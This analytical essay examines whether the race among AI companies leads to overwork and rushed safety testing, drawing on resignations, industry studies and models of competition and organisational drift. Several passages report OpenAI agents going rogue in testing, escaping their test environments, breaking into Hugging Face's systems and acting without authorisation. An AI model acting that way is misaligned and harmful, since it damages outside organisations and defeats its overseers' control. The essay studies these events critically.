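The effects measured in these studies are too small to explain a 90-hour week. The developers with the doubled target worked on about 8% more days. Even if AI caused all of ActivTrak's largest difference, it would add seven and a half hours to a five-day week. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who worked 90 hours in a week must have had other reasons, and a launch date is an obvious possibility. But they use AI much more than most workers in these studies, and nobody has measured how that affects their hours.

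This research mostly concerns pressure to use AI tools, and none of it isolates the effect of competition among AI companies. The company the Berkeley researchers studied had only 200 employees, and the one with the doubled target sells customer support software. ActivTrak grouped workers by how much they used AI, so its results can't show whether people who build frontier models work longer days than others.

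To measure the effect of the race, researchers would have to compare periods when the competition differs but the tools are the same. They could compare engineers' hours in the two weeks after a rival releases a model with the same engineers' hours in ordinary weeks, when they have the same AI tools and number of colleagues. The time stamps on code changes, which Anthropic and OpenAI already have, would give a rough answer.

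## What staff said about safety work

The AI race could do harm by changing priorities, so that staff drop or postpone checks to meet a launch date. It also tires people out, though long hours do not by themselves make an AI model less safe. Staff who do responsible AI work, which means finding and reducing the harms that a company's AI systems may cause, are best placed to notice a change in priorities.

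### Robinson's argument against sprinting

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches and, after three and a half years, was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's account of the essay.

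Robinson starts from OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards, which the company calls "iterative deployment". He describes this as trial and error, and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures". Simple probability supports him, because even a small risk adds up over repeated launches. If each launch had a 5% chance of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 46% over 12 launches and 71% over 24.

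OpenAI usually defends the method by arguing that real use exposes problems no test would find, and that people are better off meeting those problems while the systems are still weak. Robinson replies that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. A company can easily correct a chatbot's wrong answer, but he points to OpenAI's agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and to the further cases of unauthorised activity that OpenAI kept discovering. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he was writing about AI that went rogue during testing, so the harm he has in mind can come before a launch as well as after it.

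Robinson blamed the pace at which the company "sprints from one launch to the next", not his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He wrote that he might have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes".

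That complaint is about priorities more than hours. Unlike a launch, work on better ways to test models usually has no deadline. For example, a team might need four weeks to write the safety report for each launch at a company that launches something every six weeks, which leaves two weeks to improve its methods. If the company moves to a launch every four weeks, the team can still finish its reports on time, but it never starts on the improvements, even though nobody decided against them.

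He also thinks OpenAI lacks the right expertise. While there, he never met a colleague with experience in aircraft safety or preventing nuclear meltdowns. He wants frontier AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster.

Running several safety checks on a model can catch far more faults than running one, but a rushed launch can undo most of that benefit. Suppose a company runs three checks that fail independently, and each misses one dangerous fault in ten. Only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. If a tight launch date makes each check miss half the faults, one in eight gets through. That is 125 times as many, even though each check is only five times worse. Adding a fourth check under the same deadline would help less than Robinson might hope.

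The comparison with nuclear power also has limits. Reactor operators run the same design for decades and know most of the ways it can fail, while an AI company changes its product every few months and may learn what a new model can do only by testing it. Robinson himself calls the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse", and several layers of coarse tests can all miss the same problem. His comparison works best for the security of test environments, because engineers already know how to restrict an agent's internet access, monitor it and give someone the power to shut it off. These precautions are also the most relevant to the failures he describes.

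Robinson doubts that AI companies will make these changes on their own. He concludes that stronger outside incentives for safety are a large part of the answer.

### OpenAI's reply and Robinson's reliability

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He said OpenAI was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving its live monitoring.

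OpenAI's conduct that week supports part of this reply. Constantin notes that the company shelved the launch of an Astra model after it failed OpenAI's own safety tests. So a bad result could still stop a release at a company that Robinson thought was sprinting.

The reply is weaker on what happens before a release. Holding back a finished model would not have stopped agents from breaking into other organisations during testing. The work on test environments that Pusateri described should help. But a company strengthens its security because the old security wasn't good enough, so he and Robinson seem to agree about this problem. None of the measures he listed would give safety staff more time between launches.

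People have questioned Robinson's motives because he hired a public relations firm. He disclosed this in the essay and wrote that the decision to speak out was "mine alone". Hiring the firm shows that he wanted a large audience, but he could want that whether he was giving an honest warning or promoting a book.

In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), the journalist Josh Marshall, who distrusts both AI enthusiasts and doomsayers, was mostly persuaded that Robinson was a reliable narrator. Robinson had no background in Silicon Valley, joined OpenAI in 2023 as a sceptic about catastrophic risk, and came to think while working there that he could not rule it out. That change of mind makes his account more informative than if he had arrived convinced. But Marshall also suspected that three years at OpenAI had left Robinson with many of the company's assumptions, and he heard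 some of them when Robinson talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior".

Robinson's job was to explain the models and their risks to outsiders, using what the technical teams told him. He was well placed to see how much time those teams had before each launch. He is a weaker authority on whether a particular test needed another week, because he is not a programmer or data scientist.

Money is another reason for doubt. People who joined OpenAI in 2023 probably received shares that have since risen sharply, and a critic can fairly ask why someone would help with repeated launches and object only once he could afford to leave. But savings also make a person freer to speak, because he doesn't need another job in the industry, while any shares he still owns give him a reason to keep quiet. His wealth has little bearing on whether the safety teams had enough time, which his former colleagues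 could confirm or deny.

Some employees who were not leaving were also uneasy about speed. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter written after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that employees there put 394 signatures on a petition called Pacing the Frontier. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders. OpenAI denies this.

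### Coxon's charge against two companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, about a month before Robinson left OpenAI. He had spent three years on pre-training research at the two companies, and he wrote on X that both were behaving irresponsibly. He accused them of racing to build a self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". The post drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

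Coxon's complaint goes further than Robinson's. Robinson thinks OpenAI could do the work safely if it took more care and more time. Coxon objects to where the companies are heading, so an extra month of testing before each launch would not resolve his objection. His post doesn't mention long hours or tired staff, and his objection doesn't depend on how many hours people at Anthropic work.

Because he worked at both companies, he is harder to dismiss as someone with a grudge against one employer. He also included Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. If he is right, good intentions at the start did not keep Anthropic out of the race. But the post gives an overall judgment and no example of a risk that either company knowingly took. Someone who works on pre-training sees how quickly a company builds the next model, but may see little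 of the tests that come later.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about how dangerous AI could be. He was kinder about the company's conduct, writing that he believed it was "trying its best" while admitting that it had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. The two men may not disagree much about the facts. A company can do its best within a race and still move faster than its own scientists think is wise. Whether that counts as irresponsible depends on whether it could have slowed down without handing the lead to a rival. Anthropic's later decision to delay training a model suggests that it had at least some room to slow down.

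Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, lists reasons people distrust warnings from AI companies, including that they may be marketing or an attempt to shape regulation. These suspicions apply less to critics who leave the companies. A warning that AI is powerful may help sell it, but Anthropic gains little when a former researcher tells millions of people that the company behaves irresponsibly.

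### Earlier warnings about priorities

The best-known earlier resignation was Jan Leike's, from OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who resigned at about the same time. The team was meant to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people.

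Leike complained more about computing power than about time. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources, and Lawfare quotes him as saying that the team had been "struggling for compute" to do crucial research. Companies can't train or study large models without chips, so a team that lacks them falls behind however long its members work. His complaint was also unusually easy to check, since OpenAI could have published how much of the 20% the team received.

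OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders left and said it was moving the work into other research groups. A commenter on the newsletter Hyperdimensional argued that DeepMind and Meta had made similar changes, and that people like Leike were not credible narrators because they "had just lost an internal power struggle". People who lose arguments about safety know that those arguments took place, and ignoring them would leave only the winners' account, even though losing can make someone bitter.

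In August 2024 Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left OpenAI's work on the safety of future, more general systems, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked there, described a chilling effect on publishing research about risks. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, resigned later that year, partly over limits on what he could publish. He warned that in the competition between the United States and China, a "zero-sum mentality increases the likelihood of corner-cutting on safety", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The same reasoning applies to companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, another safety researcher who had left, called the race to build AI with general, human-level abilities a risky gamble.

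The people who resigned all worked at OpenAI and knew each other, so their judgments were not independent. But their resignations show that complaints about the company's priorities began well before the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into other organisations' systems.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups now had days to test the company's newest models, down from months. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient.

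OpenAI's answer to the Financial Times is partly reasonable, because an automated test that runs overnight can replace a week of manual work. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and one person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Without knowing which kind of testing OpenAI cut, it is hard to tell whether the shorter test period made the testing worse. Both reports relied heavily on unnamed people, and neither showed that OpenAI released a model with a danger that longer testing would have caught.

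Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024 asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise risks anonymously, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. OpenAI said it already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The letter was not about workload, but it helps explain why so few people who still work on a model describe its testing under their own names.

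The open letter that more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed in late 2025 was more directly about speed. They objected to what they called an "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach to AI development" and asked for a say in how Amazon uses AI, clean energy to power it, and limits on its use in surveillance and violence. Many signers had wider social concerns than Robinson and Leike, who wrote about research into dangerous models. The letter is evidence that unease about the pace extends beyond safety teams, but it has little to do with how Amazon tests a particular product.

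Some disputes were about revenue rather than speed. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a mode of ChatGPT that would allow pornographic content, according to CNN (2026). OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague and said her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". The same week a researcher resigned over OpenAI's plans for advertising. A company with no rivals might also want the income from adverts and adult content, so neither case is good evidence about the race.

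### Interviews across the industry

Nearly all of these complaints come from people at a few well-known companies, most of whom were angry enough to leave. Academic researchers have talked to a much wider group. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies.

The researchers began with 45 papers they already knew. They searched computer science databases and several broader ones by keyword, then followed citations until they found nothing new. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, deal with AI in industry and draw on evidence from the workers themselves, such as interviews, surveys or workshops. The earliest paper that qualified appeared in 2019, and the search ended in August 2025. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27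 participants each.

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Many describe managers assigning most engineers to building the model, leaving few to test it for bias or work out why it makes its decisions. They also describe the people who check the product having to work to the product team's schedule. In two of the papers, from 2024 and 2025, staff knew how to analyze systems for bias in depth, but tight deadlines left time only for superficial checks. Leaders often resisted requests for deeper analysis when it would cost money or delay a launch.

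Deng and colleagues identify understaffing as a major cause of burnout in responsible AI work. A specialist who should be testing one product for bias may also have to train colleagues, write documentation and persuade managers that the tests are worth doing. Some people gave up and moved to better-resourced work. Others feared that their reviews were turning into "check-the-box" exercises, which can be completed on time and still find very little.

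Safety work was harder at startups. Staff there often understood why they should test for bias, but they could do little of it because their companies were struggling to survive. Startups also seldom had the dedicated teams that large technology companies employ. OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to place in either group because they have the money and specialist teams of large companies, but they grew very fast and depend on selling AI models.

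The review also found progress. Before 2023, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness, or did so only because one enthusiastic colleague suggested it. More recent studies describe dedicated jobs, regular testing procedures, internal audits and committees with members from several departments. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they had noticed a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. A change in who took part can't explain that difference.

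A company can make progress on responsible AI while still giving it low priority. For example, a company might have had one responsible AI specialist and 50 engineers in 2020, and four specialists and 400 engineers by 2025. It could truthfully advertise that it had four times as many specialists, but each would have to cover 100 engineers instead of 50.

The figure of 120 counts papers, so it doesn't show what share of companies or workers have the problem. A study could mention low priority whether most of its participants complained of it or only a few did. Practitioners are also describing the neglect of their own work, and people in most departments would like more staff and time. Someone who tests software for accessibility, or writes its manual, might make similar complaints.

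It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from the AI race. About a third of the studies appeared before 2023, and some of the earliest already describe fast-paced companies that put profit first, so companies were giving this work low priority before the competition that followed ChatGPT. The race could have made the problem worse. A rise over time in the share of papers that mention it would be some evidence of that, but Deng and colleagues give only one total for the whole period.

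Most of the studies examined older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to companies that build large generative models, and they name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies to study next. The review's cut-off was August 2025, so it covers nothing that happened in 2026, including the incidents that troubled Robinson.

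Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft, one of the companies whose staff have complained of pressure. If that affected their judgment, it probably made them kinder to the industry, so their finding about low priority is more credible than their account of progress. All nine had also published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they had expertise but were judging their own field.

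The most serious weakness is that only two of the 161 papers reported a controlled experiment. An interview can reveal that a tester felt rushed, but not what she would have found with another week. A company could measure this fairly easily by giving a randomly chosen half of its product teams an extra week for safety tests, then counting the serious faults each group found before and after launch. If the extra week turned up almost nothing, managers would have a good argument for launching sooner.

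### A study of four companies

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) covers some of the companies that the review mostly misses. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using their published policies, statements by executives and employees, news reports and academic papers. He sorted this material under five headings, including how much competitive pressure each company faced and whether its ethics staff could influence decisions.

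His main idea is what he calls ethics suppression, in which a company has ethical oversight that has little effect on what it does. He distinguishes this from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look good. The people who run a suppressed ethics programme may be completely sincere, but they may be allowed to advise and not to delay a launch, or may receive a product for review only three days before it launches.

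This distinction is useful because it focuses on what a company's safety staff can do rather than what the company has written down. Robinson's reports fit it well. OpenAI published safety reports with its major launches, but the person who led the work still thought the company took too little care. Frimpong recommends minimum testing periods and reviewers with the power to postpone a release. Both would protect safety work from a sudden change in the release date.

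The evidence that competition caused the suppression is much weaker. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had already been in public disputes over ethics or governance. To learn whether competition weakens oversight, he would also have needed to study companies under less pressure, or companies under the same pressure whose safety staff kept their authority. Anthropic would have been an interesting fifth case, since it competes just as hard and says that safety is its reason for existing.

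Some of his examples also fit the theory poorly. He relies largely, for Google, on the dismissal of two prominent ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who left in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT set off the present race. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft, yet he treats the company as a sign that even mature oversight is at risk. The pressure Microsoft faces to release products quickly doesn't show that its reviewers gave way.

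Frimpong acknowledges that he relied on public sources. He interviewed nobody, saw no internal records and interpreted the material alone. He sensibly drew conclusions only where several sources agreed, but news stories often repeat one another or depend on the same few former employees. Public sources also overrepresent bad news, because when a safety team asks for two more weeks and gets them, there is usually no dispute to report. His study is best read as a clear hypothesis about how oversight could fail, with examples that make it plausible.

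### Evidence about a single release

The former employees and the researchers both describe safety staff who spend their time keeping up with launch schedules that other teams set. Both suggest that these staff can have impressive titles and published procedures without the power to delay a product. They also favour similar remedies. Robinson wants incentives from outside the company, and many practitioners in the studies found that the threat of regulation was one of the best ways to get managers to fund their work.

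The studies in the review came out before Robinson and Coxon resigned, and most of the participants worked on different products, so this agreement is not just one group repeating the other. It is therefore likely that pressure to ship often lowers the priority of safety work. But both kinds of evidence depend mainly on what people say about their own work. The review also describes an industry that slowly became more serious about responsible AI, while OpenAI's critics describe a company that became less careful. Both could be right, since the review covers few people at frontier companies.

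Neither Robinson's essay nor the 161 academic papers can show that a particular release was unsafe because staff were in a hurry. For example, OpenAI may have released GPT-5.2 earlier than it first planned. To judge whether the release date did any harm, an investigator would need the original test plan, a list of the tests staff had finished by launch day, any warnings they sent and the names of the executives who read them. The investigator would also have to find out whether a skipped test would have caught a problem.

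In a 2026 case, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that security was inadequate, months before the company's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Independent researchers also found security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

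If the account is accurate, executives heard a specific warning and gave the release schedule as their reason for carrying on. That is much stronger evidence than a general complaint about culture, and it doesn't depend on how many hours anyone worked. The emails would still not prove that better security would have contained the agents, which may have found a weakness nobody had noticed. They also don't show how OpenAI's executives treated other warnings. The executives may have received dozens that year and acted on most of them, and only the company's own records could establish how often they put a launch date ahead of a warning.

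## How competition could lead to overwork and less care

Executives who prioritize a launch date over a warning may be taking a risk on purpose, or they may have grown used to warnings about problems that never happened. Economists and safety researchers have described how each can happen. Their theories imply different patterns in working hours, promotions and test records, so evidence from inside AI companies could help distinguish between the two explanations.

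### Long hours as a signal

Kovvali and Masur (2025) point out in *Labor, Leisure, and Law* that when one person works longer, colleagues who want the same promotion have to keep up. This explains why long hours spread through an office, but not why employers accept them. Firms compete for talent, so a firm that offered the hours people wanted should find it easier to hire.

*The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976) gives the classic explanation of how competition could lead to overwork. On an imaginary production line, some people are inclined to work harder than others. The employer can't tell them apart and rewards everyone for the total output, so the hard workers in effect subsidise the rest. The employer therefore runs the line at a speed that is uncomfortable for the hard workers and worse for the others, who leave.

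The same logic could apply to hours. Suppose keen engineers would like to work 50 hours a week and others 40. A company that asks for 50 hours attracts both kinds, while one that asks for 60 attracts only the keen ones, who work ten hours more than they want in order to prove they are keen. No company can safely go back to 50 hours on its own, because everyone who wanted an easier job would apply there. Yet according to *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives* (Rebitzer and Taylor, 2010), all the companies would be more profitable if they reduced their hours together.

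*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) tested the idea at two large law firms. The partners who own a law firm share its income, so a partner who slacks off still collects a share of what the others earn. Partners therefore want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who will work hard without supervision. They can't observe that trait directly, so they look at the hours an associate bills to clients.

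Most of the associates in the survey said they would prefer shorter hours with a correspondingly lower salary, but only if other associates cut their hours too. Partners took long hours as a sign of motivation, and the condition about colleagues suggests that associates feared shorter hours would make them look lazy. If they had only found the job too long, they would have wanted fewer hours whatever their colleagues did.

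In an online survey for ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84.2% of 2,377 associates said they would take less pay in return for a lower billable-hours target. The survey was unscientific and probably attracted discontented lawyers. One would also expect people in any hard job to want shorter hours, with or without a rat race.

Long hours may be less wasteful than the rat-race theory implies. Barlevy and Neal (2016), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, see them as an audition, in which a firm discovers more future partners by giving its associates more tasks. They found that lawyers with about ten years' experience who left the partnership track cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly pay often rose. Both theories fit this finding, because lawyers who leave the track no longer need to work long hours to become partners. The theories differ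 on what would happen if every firm cut its hours. The firms would gain under the rat-race theory, but under the audition theory they would overlook some talented people.

Many staff at AI companies own shares, although the companies aren't partnerships. One engineer's effort barely affects the share price, so the company has a similar reason to look for people who will work hard anyway. The former OpenAI employee who described "cut-throat" reviews and ordinary weeks of at least 70 hours could have been in a rat race. To check, a researcher could ask staff whether they would accept less pay for a shorter week if their colleagues did the same, and use company records to see whether promotions went to people with long hours even when others did equally good work. Rebitzer and Taylor cite a study of people who had taken a business school entrance test. Longer hours when young went with faster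 pay growth later, but only among those who worked at least 48 hours a week.

Even clear evidence of a rat race, in which colleagues compete with each other, would not show that the race between AI companies causes overwork. Law firms had the same problem long before ChatGPT. If rivalry between companies is the cause, hours should jump when a rival launches a model, whereas a rat race would keep them high all year.

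The theory also leaves open whether people who work too long do worse work. A related idea about pay gives part of the answer: when employers reward only the part of a job they can measure, people neglect the rest. Suppose an engineer willingly puts in 10 units of effort without a bonus, and the value of her work is her effort on speed multiplied by her effort on care. If she splits her effort evenly, her work is worth 5 × 5 = 25. If her manager offers a bonus for speed alone, she puts all her effort into speed and none into care, so the value falls to zero.

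That result is extreme because the engineer in the example has no professional pride. Real engineers would still check some of their work. But hours, code changes and launches are much easier for a manager to count than the doubts an engineer took the time to follow up.

### A race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competition between teams instead of colleagues. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

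Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage in capability *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can draw level by reducing its own safety to *s* − *D*. Winning that way would be worth *s* − *D* to the follower, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake, so it raises *s* until the two are equal:

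*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *D*/*e*

This holds when *D* is smaller than *e*. With a bigger lead, the leader can afford complete safety.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The follower could overtake only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2. That would give it a 20% chance of success, which is worth no more to it than a 40% chance of the leader succeeding, an outcome it values half as much as its own success (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If the teams mind losing less, so that enmity falls to 0.2 while their skills and the lead stay the same, the leader takes full precautions and there is no disaster.

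| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

More teams increase the risk here, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the formulas give an average risk of 42% with two teams and 67% with five. Knowing rivals' capabilities can also increase the risk. Under the same assumptions, two teams that didn't know anyone's capability, including their own, would take full precautions. AI companies are closer to the case where teams know these capabilities, since they can tell roughly where they stand from public tests and rivals' products.

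These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a company's lead or enmity in the model's units. But the model also predicts that companies take fewer precautions when a rival is close. An investigator could test this by comparing how long a company tested each AI system with its lead over the best rival system at the time. OpenAI's shorter test periods fit the model, but they also fit the company's explanation that automated tests are more efficient. If companies tested just as little when they were far ahead, the model would be wrong about the cause of the short tests.

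The assumption of a single winner is the hardest to accept. OpenAI stayed in business after Google released Gemini 3, and released a new AI model within weeks. A company that expects another chance soon loses less by waiting, which has much the same effect as lower enmity. But Sergey Brin told Google's staff that "the final race" had begun, and a leader who believes that may cut corners as the model predicts, even if the race never ends.

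The model also assumes that safety always slows development. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one reader objected that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. The objection holds for many precautions, such as preventing a coding agent from deleting its user's files, which customers would want anyway. It applies less to tests for whether a model could help someone build a weapon, since few customers would notice if a company skipped them.

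The model leaves out worker fatigue. It assumes that management picks a safety level and the staff deliver it exactly. Longer hours would presumably raise a team's capability, so if both teams worked weekends, the lead and the safety level would stay the same, and everyone would be exhausted without either team gaining on the other. If only the leader's staff worked weekends, its lead would grow and the formula would give a higher safety level. A theory of how exhaustion could cause an accident has to include what the staff do.

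### Drifting towards an accident

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen theorised that organisations move around inside three limits. One is the cost at which the organisation goes bankrupt, another is the workload at which staff can't cope, and the third is the point at which accidents happen. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff try to avoid overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to push the organisation towards an accident.

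People notice problems with cost and workload much sooner than they notice weaker testing. Everyone knows within days that a launch is late or a team is worn out, but a weaker test may do no visible harm for years. For example, a tester might have 40 checks to run before each release and time for only 35, so she drops five that have never found anything. If each release has a 0.5% chance of containing a serious fault that only those five would catch, there is about a 90% chance that 20 releases will pass without one. She could reasonably decide that the checks were a waste of time, and she might drop five more at the next tight deadline.

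Nobody in this example decides to make the product less safe, which is the main difference from the race model. Rasmussen was wary of blaming accidents on human error because people never follow rules to the letter, so investigators can nearly always find a rule that someone broke. Disciplining the tester would leave her replacement with the same 40 checks and the same deadline.

He also saw that extra layers of protection can hide the problem. If one layer fails and the next catches the fault, there is no accident and nobody repairs the first layer. So the redundancy that David Robinson admired in nuclear plants would help an AI company only if staff had time to keep testing each layer.

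In this theory, tired staff have more reason to take shortcuts and are more likely to miss something when they do check. Kovvali and Masur note that fatigue is a major contributor to accidents, and they cite a newspaper report that lists it as a factor in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. But fatigue was only one of several causes, and the comparison with AI companies is loose. A refinery operator may have minutes to react, while someone at an AI company who misreads a test result can often correct it the next day. The danger is greatest when the launch comes before then.

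The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar drift at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time, they studied the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the flights continued. Damage that had once alarmed them came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

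On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working and advised against launching. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and the engineers' own bosses then withdrew the advice. Vaughan argued that managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and that years of pressure to launch had shaped what people there saw as an acceptable risk. She rejected the view that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

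Her study covers one organisation, and she already knew the outcome. Many organisations have recurring faults but never have a disaster. Rasmussen's theory has a similar weakness, because almost any accident looks like the end of a drift in hindsight. A fair test would use records from before an accident. If the theory applies to AI companies, skipped checks and repeated exceptions should gradually become more common as workloads rise, without an order from management.

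The software firm that told its engineers to double their output shows hints of this drift. People there came to review a smaller share of the code changes, with no visible harm. That could be an early stage of drift or a sensible decision to stop unnecessary reviews. The OpenAI executives who reportedly answered a security warning by pointing to the release schedule made an open choice, which fits the race model better than gradual drift.

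### When safety helps a company compete

Competition can also make companies more careful. A bank that wants a coding agent will avoid one with a record of leaking data. If a company's model causes a scandal, its customers can move to a rival, which they couldn't do if it had a monopoly. Courts may also order the company to pay for the damage.

Suppose the race model is changed so that customers' trust makes up for half of the ground a company loses by taking precautions. Skimping on safety would then gain the follower only half as much, so it would have to cut safety twice as much to catch up. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level would double from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%.

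But customers can reward only the safety they notice. They can see that an agent deleted their files, but not whether the company tested for dangerous abilities for two days or six. Sometimes they want fewer precautions, as Brin did when he complained about "nanny products". And some victims are not customers. Hugging Face had no say in how carefully OpenAI tested the agents that broke into its systems.

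Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts see this mismatch across the field. In late 2025 they asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds and let them revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. They placed most of the responsibility on governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI, so the people best able to prevent harm are not the ones most likely to suffer it.

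The experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, at 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. With practical precautions, they put the chance at 10% or less. These figures are opinions, not measured frequencies, but they suggest that the experts thought precautions could reduce the danger from the race.

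Legal liability protects people who never chose the product, but it works poorly for the largest harms because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion considers a release with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. A richer company would have more to lose, and compulsory insurance could close some of the gap.

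Sales figures could show how strongly the market rewards safety. If customers care about safety in general, OpenAI should have lost business to its rivals after its agents attacked other organisations, even among customers the attacks did not affect. An AI company's decision to delay a model is weaker evidence, because executives may delay out of conviction or fear of regulators without expecting to gain customers.

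## Company and legal checks on pressure

Reports of 70-hour weeks at an AI company are not enough to show that nobody there can stop a dangerous release. The pressure must also be real and affect decisions about safety, and the company's checks must fail to stop it.

### From tired staff to weak checks

The interviews and memos leave little doubt that some staff work under heavy pressure, but they don't show how many. Some of the evidence that this pressure reaches safety work comes from management. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in 2026, Mark Chen told staff in a memo reported by WIRED that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often. As a result, he wrote, OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen was announcing a reorganisation, so he had a reason to stress the problem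 it was supposed to solve. But few executives would volunteer that faster releases make safety harder to manage if it weren't true.

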